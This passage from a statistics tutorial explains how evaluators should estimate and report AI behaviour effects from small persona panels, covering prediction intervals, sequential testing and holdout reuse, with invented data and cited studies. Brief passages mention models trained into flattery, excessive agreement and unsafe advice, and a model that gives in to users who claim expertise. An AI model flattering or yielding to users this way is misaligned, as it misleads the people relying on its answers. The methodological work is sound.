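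To tell a user what to expect, evaluators can give a *prediction interval*, which covers the result for one new persona. It combines the uncertainty in the mean with the differences between personas. For a seventh persona tested with 50 prompts, it runs from about −27 to 51 points. Testing more personas would make the mean more precise but hardly shorten this interval, because the personas would still differ.

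Mukherjee and colleagues compare a good average pattern with prediction for a new case, using language models in place of personas. They fitted a single line to runs from all five models, relating misbehaviour on the training topic to misbehaviour on another topic. In the 14 topic pairs in their main comparison, the line explained at least 90% of the variance on the transformed scale.

They then left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four, and used it to predict the left-out model's results. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than using the left-out model's own average, and a negative score means worse than that. The median score was 0.94 for flattery and excessive agreement and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 7 of the 50 scores were negative.

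The lowest score was −6.81, for predicting how often OLMo-3-7B gave unsafe cooking advice after training on extreme sports. That score makes the prediction look worse than it was. It compares the prediction's error with the error from always guessing OLMo's average rate, which was small because the rate varied little between runs. The prediction's typical error was 14.3 percentage points, compared with a median of 10.1 across all the tests for unsafe advice. Evaluators who report such a score should also give the error in percentage points.

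The 50 scores come from five models, two of which belong to the same family, so at most five clusters support a claim about new models. Mukherjee and colleagues call the relationship "universal" in a heading, but they also caution that "strong pooled fits do not guarantee accurate prediction for every held-out model". The caution fits the evidence better than the heading. The line summarizes these five models well and is a promising first guess for a sixth.

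### A larger effect in one group

Suppose personas A, C and D are experts and B, E and F are novices. The novices' mean effect is 18.7 points and the experts' is 5.3. The difference is 13.3 points, but its 95% interval runs from −17 to 44 because each mean comes from only three personas.

An evaluator who looks at the effects first can find a split with a larger difference. If A, B and C, the personas with the three lowest effects, are all over 60, the difference between older and younger users is 21.3 points, with an ordinary t interval from 1.4 to 41.3. That interval excludes zero but isn't valid, because the evaluator chose the grouping with the largest possible difference. Six personas can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and they differ in enough respects that some attribute is likely to match a favourable split. Even for a grouping chosen in advance, a test that compares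 the observed difference with the differences from all possible splits can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10.

#### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a comparison

People often compare two results by checking whether their intervals overlap. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors and many observations, 95% intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are 2.77 standard errors apart, because the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one estimate. Estimates between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors apart therefore differ significantly even though their intervals overlap.

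The error is much larger when both results come from the same personas. Suppose the developers try a second fine-tuning recipe on the invented panel:

| Persona (invented data) | A | B | C | D | E | F | Mean | 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipe | −6 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 34 | 12 | −2.8 to 26.8 |
| Second recipe | −2 | 14 | 11 | 28 | 27 | 42 | 20 | 3.8 to 36.2 |
| Difference | 4 | 12 | 3 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 to 12.6 |

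The two recipes' intervals overlap for most of their length, but the second recipe did better under every persona, and the interval for the difference is clearly above zero. If r is the correlation between the two estimates, the variance of their difference is

$$\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2-2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2$$

Here r is about 0.96, because a persona that responds strongly to one recipe also responds strongly to the other. The last term removes almost all of the variance, and that term can't be worked out from the separate intervals.

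The interval for the difference between the two recipes supports the claim that the second transfers better. It would be wrong to base that claim on the second recipe's interval excluding zero while the first one's includes it, because in another dataset that could happen even when the recipes differ by a point or less.

### An interval that extends past the longest task

Some of the most closely watched measurements of AI progress also have wide intervals. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks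 METR was using.

In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes the bootstrap behind this interval, which redraws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then the model's attempts at each task. The suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families. Redrawing families suits a claim about new tasks of the same kinds, and 80 clusters are far more than a typical persona panel has. The later stages probably make the interval somewhat wider than necessary, as redrawing rows within personas does.

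But the 80 families don't contribute equally to the estimate for a very capable model. It succeeds at most of the short tasks, so the few long ones largely determine its horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate from about 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks. The invented panel depends on persona F in the same way.

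No task in the March suite took longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the Mythos interval, 55 hours, comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data. The bootstrap assumes that the curve has the right shape, but METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. It found that tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, whereas METR's model has difficulty rising steadily with the time people take.

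METR's intervals also leave out errors in the task lengths. Some lengths are researchers' estimates, and METR calculates that only about 80% of these are within a factor of four of the true value. Correcting for such errors might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

The interval therefore supports the claim that the Mythos horizon is longer than a few hours on software tasks like these. It doesn't support "at least 16 hours" as a statistical lower limit, since it starts at 8.5 hours. It also doesn't support claims about other kinds of work. In a January post about the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually.

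The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 lies inside the Mythos interval, but this doesn't show that the two models are equally capable. METR resamples separately for each model, so subtracting its published intervals doesn't give a valid interval for the difference. According to the January post, models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes comparisons somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Comparing the models directly would require drawing one set of tasks per replicate and using it for both.

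An interval that is too wide for one claim can be narrow enough for another. In its January post, METR declines to say whether Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but stands by the long-run growth rate. Horizons have risen from seconds to hours since 2019, so a twofold error in each estimate hardly changes the trend.

METR's researchers published revised measurements in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks address the extrapolation directly, which more attempts at the old tasks could not do.

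### Why selected results are too large

If the true mean effect in the invented pool is 8 points, only estimates above about 15 points reach significance, so every significant estimate overstates the effect. In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this exaggeration a *type M error*, for magnitude. Their *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

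If the standard error were always 5.75, about 12% of studies would reach significance, and the significant estimates would average 17.6 points, 2.2 times the true effect of 8 points (an exaggeration ratio of 2.2). In practice the standard error varies between panels, and a panel whose personas happen to be alike can reach significance with a smaller estimate. With this variation included, about 21% of studies reach significance, with an average estimate of about 14.4 points and a ratio of 1.8. With 25 personas and 12 prompts each, the average significant estimate would be about 10.5 points, much closer to the true effect.

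Gelman and Carlin also describe *type S errors*, in which a significant estimate has the wrong sign. These are very rare when the true effect is 8 points. If the true effect were only 1 point and the standard error were fixed at 5.75, about a quarter of significant results would have the wrong sign.

The confidence interval doesn't correct for this selection. Its 95% coverage refers to all studies, including those that nobody reports.

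Selecting one persona from a panel has the same effect. In Nakajima's study, persona p13 cooperated 33% of the time when games were unlikely to continue and 75% when they were likely to. This increase was five times the panel's average and satisfied a preregistered rule. The discussion Nakajima had written in advance for such a case called it an existence result. But the rule covered 32 combinations of persona and wording and was satisfied if any one of them passed. External reviewers pointed out that it made no allowance for the number of combinations.

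Nakajima then estimated how often the largest increase in the whole search would be at least this big by chance. The estimate was 5.9% under the original rule and 4.3% when a percentile bootstrap decided which combinations were eligible. When exact intervals decided eligibility, p13 no longer qualified. With only six games per condition, that strictest version could not have produced a value below 7.5%, so its result isn't strong evidence against p13 either.

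Nakajima reported all three analyses instead of publishing only the 4.3%, noted that nobody had planned them before the data existed, and rightly called p13 "a replication target rather than a finding". The next test can focus on p13, with enough games to measure the change properly. The estimate from that test will probably be smaller than 42 percentage points.

### Do these standards suppress useful pilots?

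Researchers who run small checks may object that almost none of their work could meet these requirements. A panel of six personas can take weeks if people write and grade everything, and a strict reviewer might still reject the result because its interval includes zero. Early evidence about a dangerous behaviour could then go unpublished until someone tested 30 personas. These researchers may argue that publishing a rough estimate is better than waiting for a precise one that might never be produced.

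The objection is right that published effects will be exaggerated if journals and laboratories publish only the intervals that exclude zero. But the requirements concern the wording of claims, so a pilot can still report its estimate without claiming that the effect transfers.

Inconclusive estimates are also worth reporting because others can pool them. Suppose a second team draws six different personas from the same pool, regardless of the first result, and finds a mean effect of 10 points with the same spread. Its interval is −4.8 to 24.8, so neither team can claim transfer from its own data. Together, the 12 persona effects have a mean of 11 points and an interval from 2.4 to 19.6, which excludes zero. Pooling requires the individual persona effects, or at least the mean, the standard deviation and the number of personas from each team. Both teams also have to measure the same behaviour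 in the same way.

A developer can also act on an interval that is too wide to support a strong claim, and still describe it accurately. For example, they may reasonably adopt a change that is easy to make and reverse because its most likely effect is 12 points, or delay a release because a harmful effect of 25 points remains possible.

### Sentences for the report

Evaluators can adapt these sentences to their own results. All the numbers come from the invented example.

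| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| "The effect generalises to unseen users." | "Across six personas drawn at random from our pool, corrections rose by 12 points on average (95% t interval −2.8 to 26.8). The data are compatible with no average effect and with a large one." |
| "The model meets the 12-point release criterion." | "The estimate equals our criterion of 12 points, but the true average could be well below it." |
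| "There was no significant effect on held-out personas." | "We could not determine whether the average effect is above zero. An average increase of 25 points remains plausible." |
| "Any effect is negligible." | "We could not show that the effect is within our margin of 5 points (90% interval 0.4 to 23.6)." |
| "The effect is robust across personas." | "The measured effect was positive under five of the six personas and ranged from −6 to 34 points." |
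| "Novices respond more than experts." | "The estimated effect was 13 points larger for novices (95% interval −17 to 44), with three personas in each group." |
| "The effect is significant (n = 300)." | "For these six personas, the average increase was 12 points (95% interval 6.9 to 17.1). This interval does not cover other personas." |

Next to the main result, the evaluators should state how they chose the personas, how many prompts each received, and whether they fixed the analysis before seeing the scores. If they looked at several outcomes or groups, they should say how many, including those they don't discuss.

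## Adding personas after a first result

After an inconclusive check like the one in the invented example, most evaluators will want to test more personas, and another six would add information. But an ordinary 95% interval assumes that the evaluators fixed the number of personas beforehand, and here they would be adding more only because the first six didn't settle the question.

### Four personas, then six, then sixteen

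Cochinescu (2026), in *Love for Believable AI*, twice enlarged a panel of scripted personas. The study adds a memory layer to a small language model so that it treats a familiar user differently from a stranger. The personas talk to the system over six sessions. The main measure, *divergence*, averages four differences between how the system treats the known user and how it treats a stranger, such as longer replies and more references to shared history.

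Including any user's history in the prompt produces some divergence. To isolate the part that depends on the particular person, Cochinescu also gave the system another user's history. The person-specific margin is the divergence with the person's own history minus the divergence with the other user's, and the protocol required a margin of at least 0.02.

| Personas | Divergence | Margin | 90% interval for the margin | Margin as a share of divergence |
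|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.248 | 0.027 | – | 11% |
| 6 fresh | 0.301 | 0.095 | 0.018 to 0.110 | 32% |
| 16 fresh | 0.230 | 0.023 | 0.005 to 0.037 | 10% |

Cochinescu moved from four personas to six because two results were at or near their thresholds. The six-persona margin was almost five times the required 0.02. It passed because the protocol compared only the point estimate with that requirement. The interval starts at 0.018, so it doesn't rule out a margin below 0.02.

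The estimate of 0.095 also lies near the top of its interval. The margin is a difference between medians, and the median of six values depends on the middle two, so resampling a few personas can lower the margin a lot.

A rule based on point estimates is lenient when panels are small. Using a rough normal approximation based on the two intervals, we estimate that if the true margin were zero, a panel of six personas would pass about a quarter of the time and a panel of sixteen about 2% of the time. If the true margin were exactly 0.02, a panel of any size would pass about half the time.

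The person-specific share of divergence seemed to be about one third with six personas but was about one tenth with sixteen, because the margin fell by three quarters while divergence fell by only one quarter. The first four personas had also given about one tenth. Dividing the ends of the six-persona interval by 0.301 gives shares from 6% to 37%, so the estimate of one third was never well supported.

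The sixteen-persona margin was positive in 11 of 16 runs, and a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 16 tosses about 10% of the time. On a second set of prompts, the margin was 0.0198, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.026. This margin is 0.0002 below the threshold of 0.02, but the evidence is practically the same as for the margin of 0.023 that passed.

Cochinescu acknowledges several limits. All results come from one model with 0.5 billion parameters, which wrote lines of words copied from a supplied list instead of ordinary replies. Each run paired one persona with one random seed, so nobody can tell whether the runs differ because of the personas or the seeds, or which of the two a larger study should add. Some personas also supplied the "wrong" history for another run, so an unusual persona could affect two runs that the bootstrap treats as independent. Outsiders can't verify that the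 criteria came before the results, because both entered the public repository together, so Cochinescu avoids the word "preregistered". The shaded bands in the plot show the range of the four run values, not confidence intervals.

### How a second look raises the error rate

Suppose the evaluators test six personas at the 5% level and, if the result isn't significant, add six more and test all 12 at the 5% level. If the true effect is zero, the first test gives a false positive in 5% of studies. Some of the remaining studies then give a false positive on the second test, so the overall false positive rate is above 5%.

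Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the total for equally spaced looks at accumulating data:

| Looks, each at the 5% level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies with at least one false positive | 5% | 8% | 11% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

The total false positive rate for two looks is below 10% because both tests include the first six personas, so their results often agree. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain eventually.

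These figures assume normal data with a known variance, but small samples behave similarly. In *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, Szucs (2016) simulated t tests that started with six participants, repeating the test after adding each new one. The false positive rate passed 10% by the tenth participant and 15% by the sixteenth. Replacing participants also raises the rate, even when they are chosen at random. When Szucs replaced random members of a sample of 16 and retested after each swap, the rate passed 10% after four swaps.

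Testing a fresh panel each time still raises the false-positive rate if any success counts. At the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 9.75% for two panels and 14.3% for three. Cochinescu reported every panel, so readers can see that the most impressive one was not typical. Publishing only the panel of six would have given a very different impression.

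Bayesian methods can also produce too many false positives when researchers check the results repeatedly. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated trials of a treatment with no benefit, stopping each trial as soon as the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 97.5%. With 20 looks at the data, the false positive rate was about 13.5% instead of the intended 2.5%.

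*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that repeated testing also raises the power to detect real effects. That is a good reason to plan for a second look and adjust the threshold.

### Designs that allow for more personas

Take the earlier second panel of six, with a mean effect of 10 points, but suppose that the same evaluators drew it after seeing their first result. The 12 pooled effects have an ordinary p-value of 0.0164. What the evaluators may conclude depends on the design they chose beforehand:

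| Design | 95% interval | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed final size of 12, analysed once | 2.4 to 19.6 | yes |
| Two planned looks with Pocock's threshold | 1.3 to 20.7 | yes |
| Confidence sequence, any number of looks | −3.3 to 25.3 | no |
| Fresh panel (the second six alone) | −4.8 to 24.8 | no |

#### A fixed final size

The simplest design is to choose the final number of personas in advance and test the effect only after reaching it. The ordinary t interval then applies, even to a small panel. Evaluators can still check that the grader works before then. When language models play the personas, a large fixed panel may be affordable. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a benchmark of persuasion, used 100 personas per condition in six-turn conversations and resampled persons to get its intervals.

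#### Group-sequential thresholds

In a *group-sequential design*, evaluators fix the number of looks at the data in advance and use a threshold stricter than 5% at each one. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, Pocock's method sets the threshold for each look at 0.0294 if there are two looks, 0.0221 if there are three and 0.0158 if there are five. The pooled p-value of 0.0164 passes if the evaluators planned two looks but narrowly fails if they planned five, so they can't choose the number of looks afterwards.

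O'Brien and Fleming proposed significance thresholds that are very strict early and close to 0.05 at the end. For two looks, they are about 0.005 and 0.048. With six personas, meeting the first threshold would require an estimate about 4.7 standard errors from zero, or 27 points in the invented panel. These thresholds suit evaluators who mainly want to keep the final analysis powerful and would stop early only for an overwhelming result.

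Both sets of thresholds come from a large-sample normal approximation, which is less reliable with few clusters. Xu, Mütze and colleagues (2024), in *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs*, simulated trials with as few as five participants per arm at each stage. The standard thresholds gave too many false positives in small samples. Converting them to the t distribution, as the table above does, helped only partly and sometimes made the test too conservative. A permutation test that shuffles participants only within their own stage did better when the arms were equal in size.

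Xu and colleagues compared two separate groups, whereas a persona check has one paired effect per persona. The natural equivalent for paired effects is the sign-flip test. With six personas, its smallest possible p-value is 0.031, so a first look could never meet Pocock's threshold of 0.0294.

Evaluators can enlarge a planned sample without a stricter threshold in one case, when the conditional power partway through the study is high enough. *Conditional power* is the chance, given the data so far, that the finished study will be significant. *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size* gives an example in which the data are checked after 55 of 110 planned observations. Enlarging the sample at that point doesn't raise the error rate if the conditional power is at least 43%. With a t test, the error rate may rise slightly. The exception doesn't apply to the invented check, because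 the evaluators had already finished their planned six personas and run the final test.

#### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. In at least 95% of studies, every interval in the series contains the true value. Evaluators can therefore add personas one at a time, check the interval whenever they like, and stop for any reason.

The interval is based on a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets at fair odds against the hypothesis that the mean effect is μ. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. The interval keeps every μ for which the bettor's money is still below 20 units.

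Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance*, construct such bets for normal data. For n persona effects, let S be the sum of their signed distances from μ and V the sum of the squared distances. One version of the bet is then worth

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\left(\frac{V}{V-S^2/(n+1)}\right)^{n/2}$$

For μ = 0, this is 1.7 after the first six personas and 5.3 after all 12, well below 20. The interval runs from about −19 to 43 after six personas and from −3.3 to 25.3 after 12. It is much wider than the t interval because it also allows for extra looks at the data that the evaluators didn't take.

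This method assumes that persona effects are normally distributed, but it doesn't need many personas. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) extends the large-sample approximation to repeated looks, so its method is risky with a handful of personas. The methods in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) need neither a large sample nor a particular distribution, but such weak assumptions lead to very wide intervals when there are few personas. Even for a single look, the simplest bound for scores between 0 and 100% (Hoeffding's) would extend 111 points either side of the mean effect across six personas, which covers every possible effect.

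Being free to look at the data at any time also reduces power. In the trial that Sokolova and Sokolov simulated, with 20 planned looks, a group-sequential rule detected the effect 86.1% of the time and a betting method 72.3%. Under continuous monitoring, the betting method detected it more often. An evaluator who expects to look twice should probably plan both looks in advance.

#### A fresh confirmatory panel

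The evaluators can also treat the first panel as a pilot, draw new personas, and analyse only those. The test on the new panel keeps its ordinary 5% error rate whatever the first result was, as long as this is the only confirmatory panel. The first six personas then no longer count towards the claim, and six new ones are too few, as the last row of the table shows.

### When held-out personas stop being held out

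So far the model has stayed the same while the panel grew. In practice, developers often read the first results and change something.

Suppose researchers read persona A's conversations, notice that the model gives in whenever A claims expertise, and add a sentence to the system prompt that fixes this for A. A's effect rises from −6 to 14, and the other personas' effects stay the same. The panel mean rises from 12 to 15.3, and the t interval now runs from 3.8 to 26.9. The result has gone from inconclusive to positive, although the change may do very little for other users.

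*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that an estimate from held-out data is valid because the model is independent of those data, and that this independence is lost once a result guides the next version. Ordinary corrections for multiple tests don't cover this case, because they assume that all the versions were chosen before anyone saw a result.

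Dwork and colleagues propose a *reusable holdout*, which limits what developers learn about the held-out data. The developers submit each question to an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the answers on the training data and the held-out data. If the answers are close, the developers learn only that. Otherwise, they get the held-out answer with random noise added. With a large enough holdout, developers can ask a great many questions without overfitting to it.

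A panel of six personas is far too small for this guarantee, which comes from *differential privacy*: adding enough noise to the answer to mask the influence of any single data point. One persona's effect can lie anywhere from −100 to 100 points, so replacing one of the six can move the mean by up to 33 points. Noise on that scale would obscure an effect of 12 points. With 10,000 personas, replacing one could move the mean by at most 0.02 points.

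*The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends exploring one set of data freely and confirming the resulting hypotheses on another before publication. For personas, this means keeping a development panel that anyone may read and a sealed panel that nobody opens until the model, prompts and grader are final.

The partiality study shows why this matters for prompts too. Cochinescu's first version lowered reply quality by more than the protocol allowed, so it was revised. The four-persona margin of 0.027 came from testing the revised version with new random seeds on the same four personas that had guided the revision. The later panels used new personas but kept the calibrated prompts. On those prompts, the quality difference from the unmodified model in the sixteen-persona panel was 0.004, within the permitted 0.05. On the second set of prompts it was 0.083, a breach of the limit that new personas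 alone would not have revealed. The breach occurred because the longer replies there received higher quality scores.

### Pool, replace or stop

Evaluators with an inconclusive first panel can work through these questions in order:

1. **Has anyone used the results to change the model, the prompts, the grader or the exclusion rules?** If so, *replace* the panel. The old personas become development data, and a new panel, sized for the claim, supplies the estimate. If the prompts guided the change, replace those as well.
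2. **If nothing changed, did the original plan include a second stage?** If so, *pool* the old and new persona effects and use the planned threshold. Both stages need the same model version, grader, persona pool and way of choosing prompts, and no persona may count twice.
3. **If there was no such plan, can the team afford a panel large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters?** If so, *replace*: draw a fresh panel of that size and base the claim on it alone. The evaluators can report the pooled estimate beside it as a description, with the number of looks.
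4. **Otherwise, *stop*** and report the first interval as inconclusive.

The third question applies to the invented check. Nobody changed anything, but the plan ended at six personas. The evaluators should therefore draw at least 13 new ones, as calculated earlier, or 26 if they want to allow for uncertainty in the spread.

Pooling panels can carry an early fluke into the combined estimate. Weighting Cochinescu's two fresh panels by their number of personas gives an average margin of about 0.043, twice the requirement, but about 60% of that figure comes from the six personas in the smaller panel. These figures are rough because the margins are differences between medians. Pooled results from panels like these should be reported alongside the two separate estimates.

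Stopping is also right when the remaining plausible effects are all too small to matter. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest stopping once the upper end of a confidence sequence falls below the smallest important effect. Stopping early for lack of promise doesn't create false positives. In simulations of online experiments, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that doing so without adjustment pushed the false positive rate below 5%, though it also greatly reduced power. The invented panel is far from that point, because its interval still includes an effect of 26 points. If its evaluators stop, it is because they lack the resources for more personas, and they should say so.
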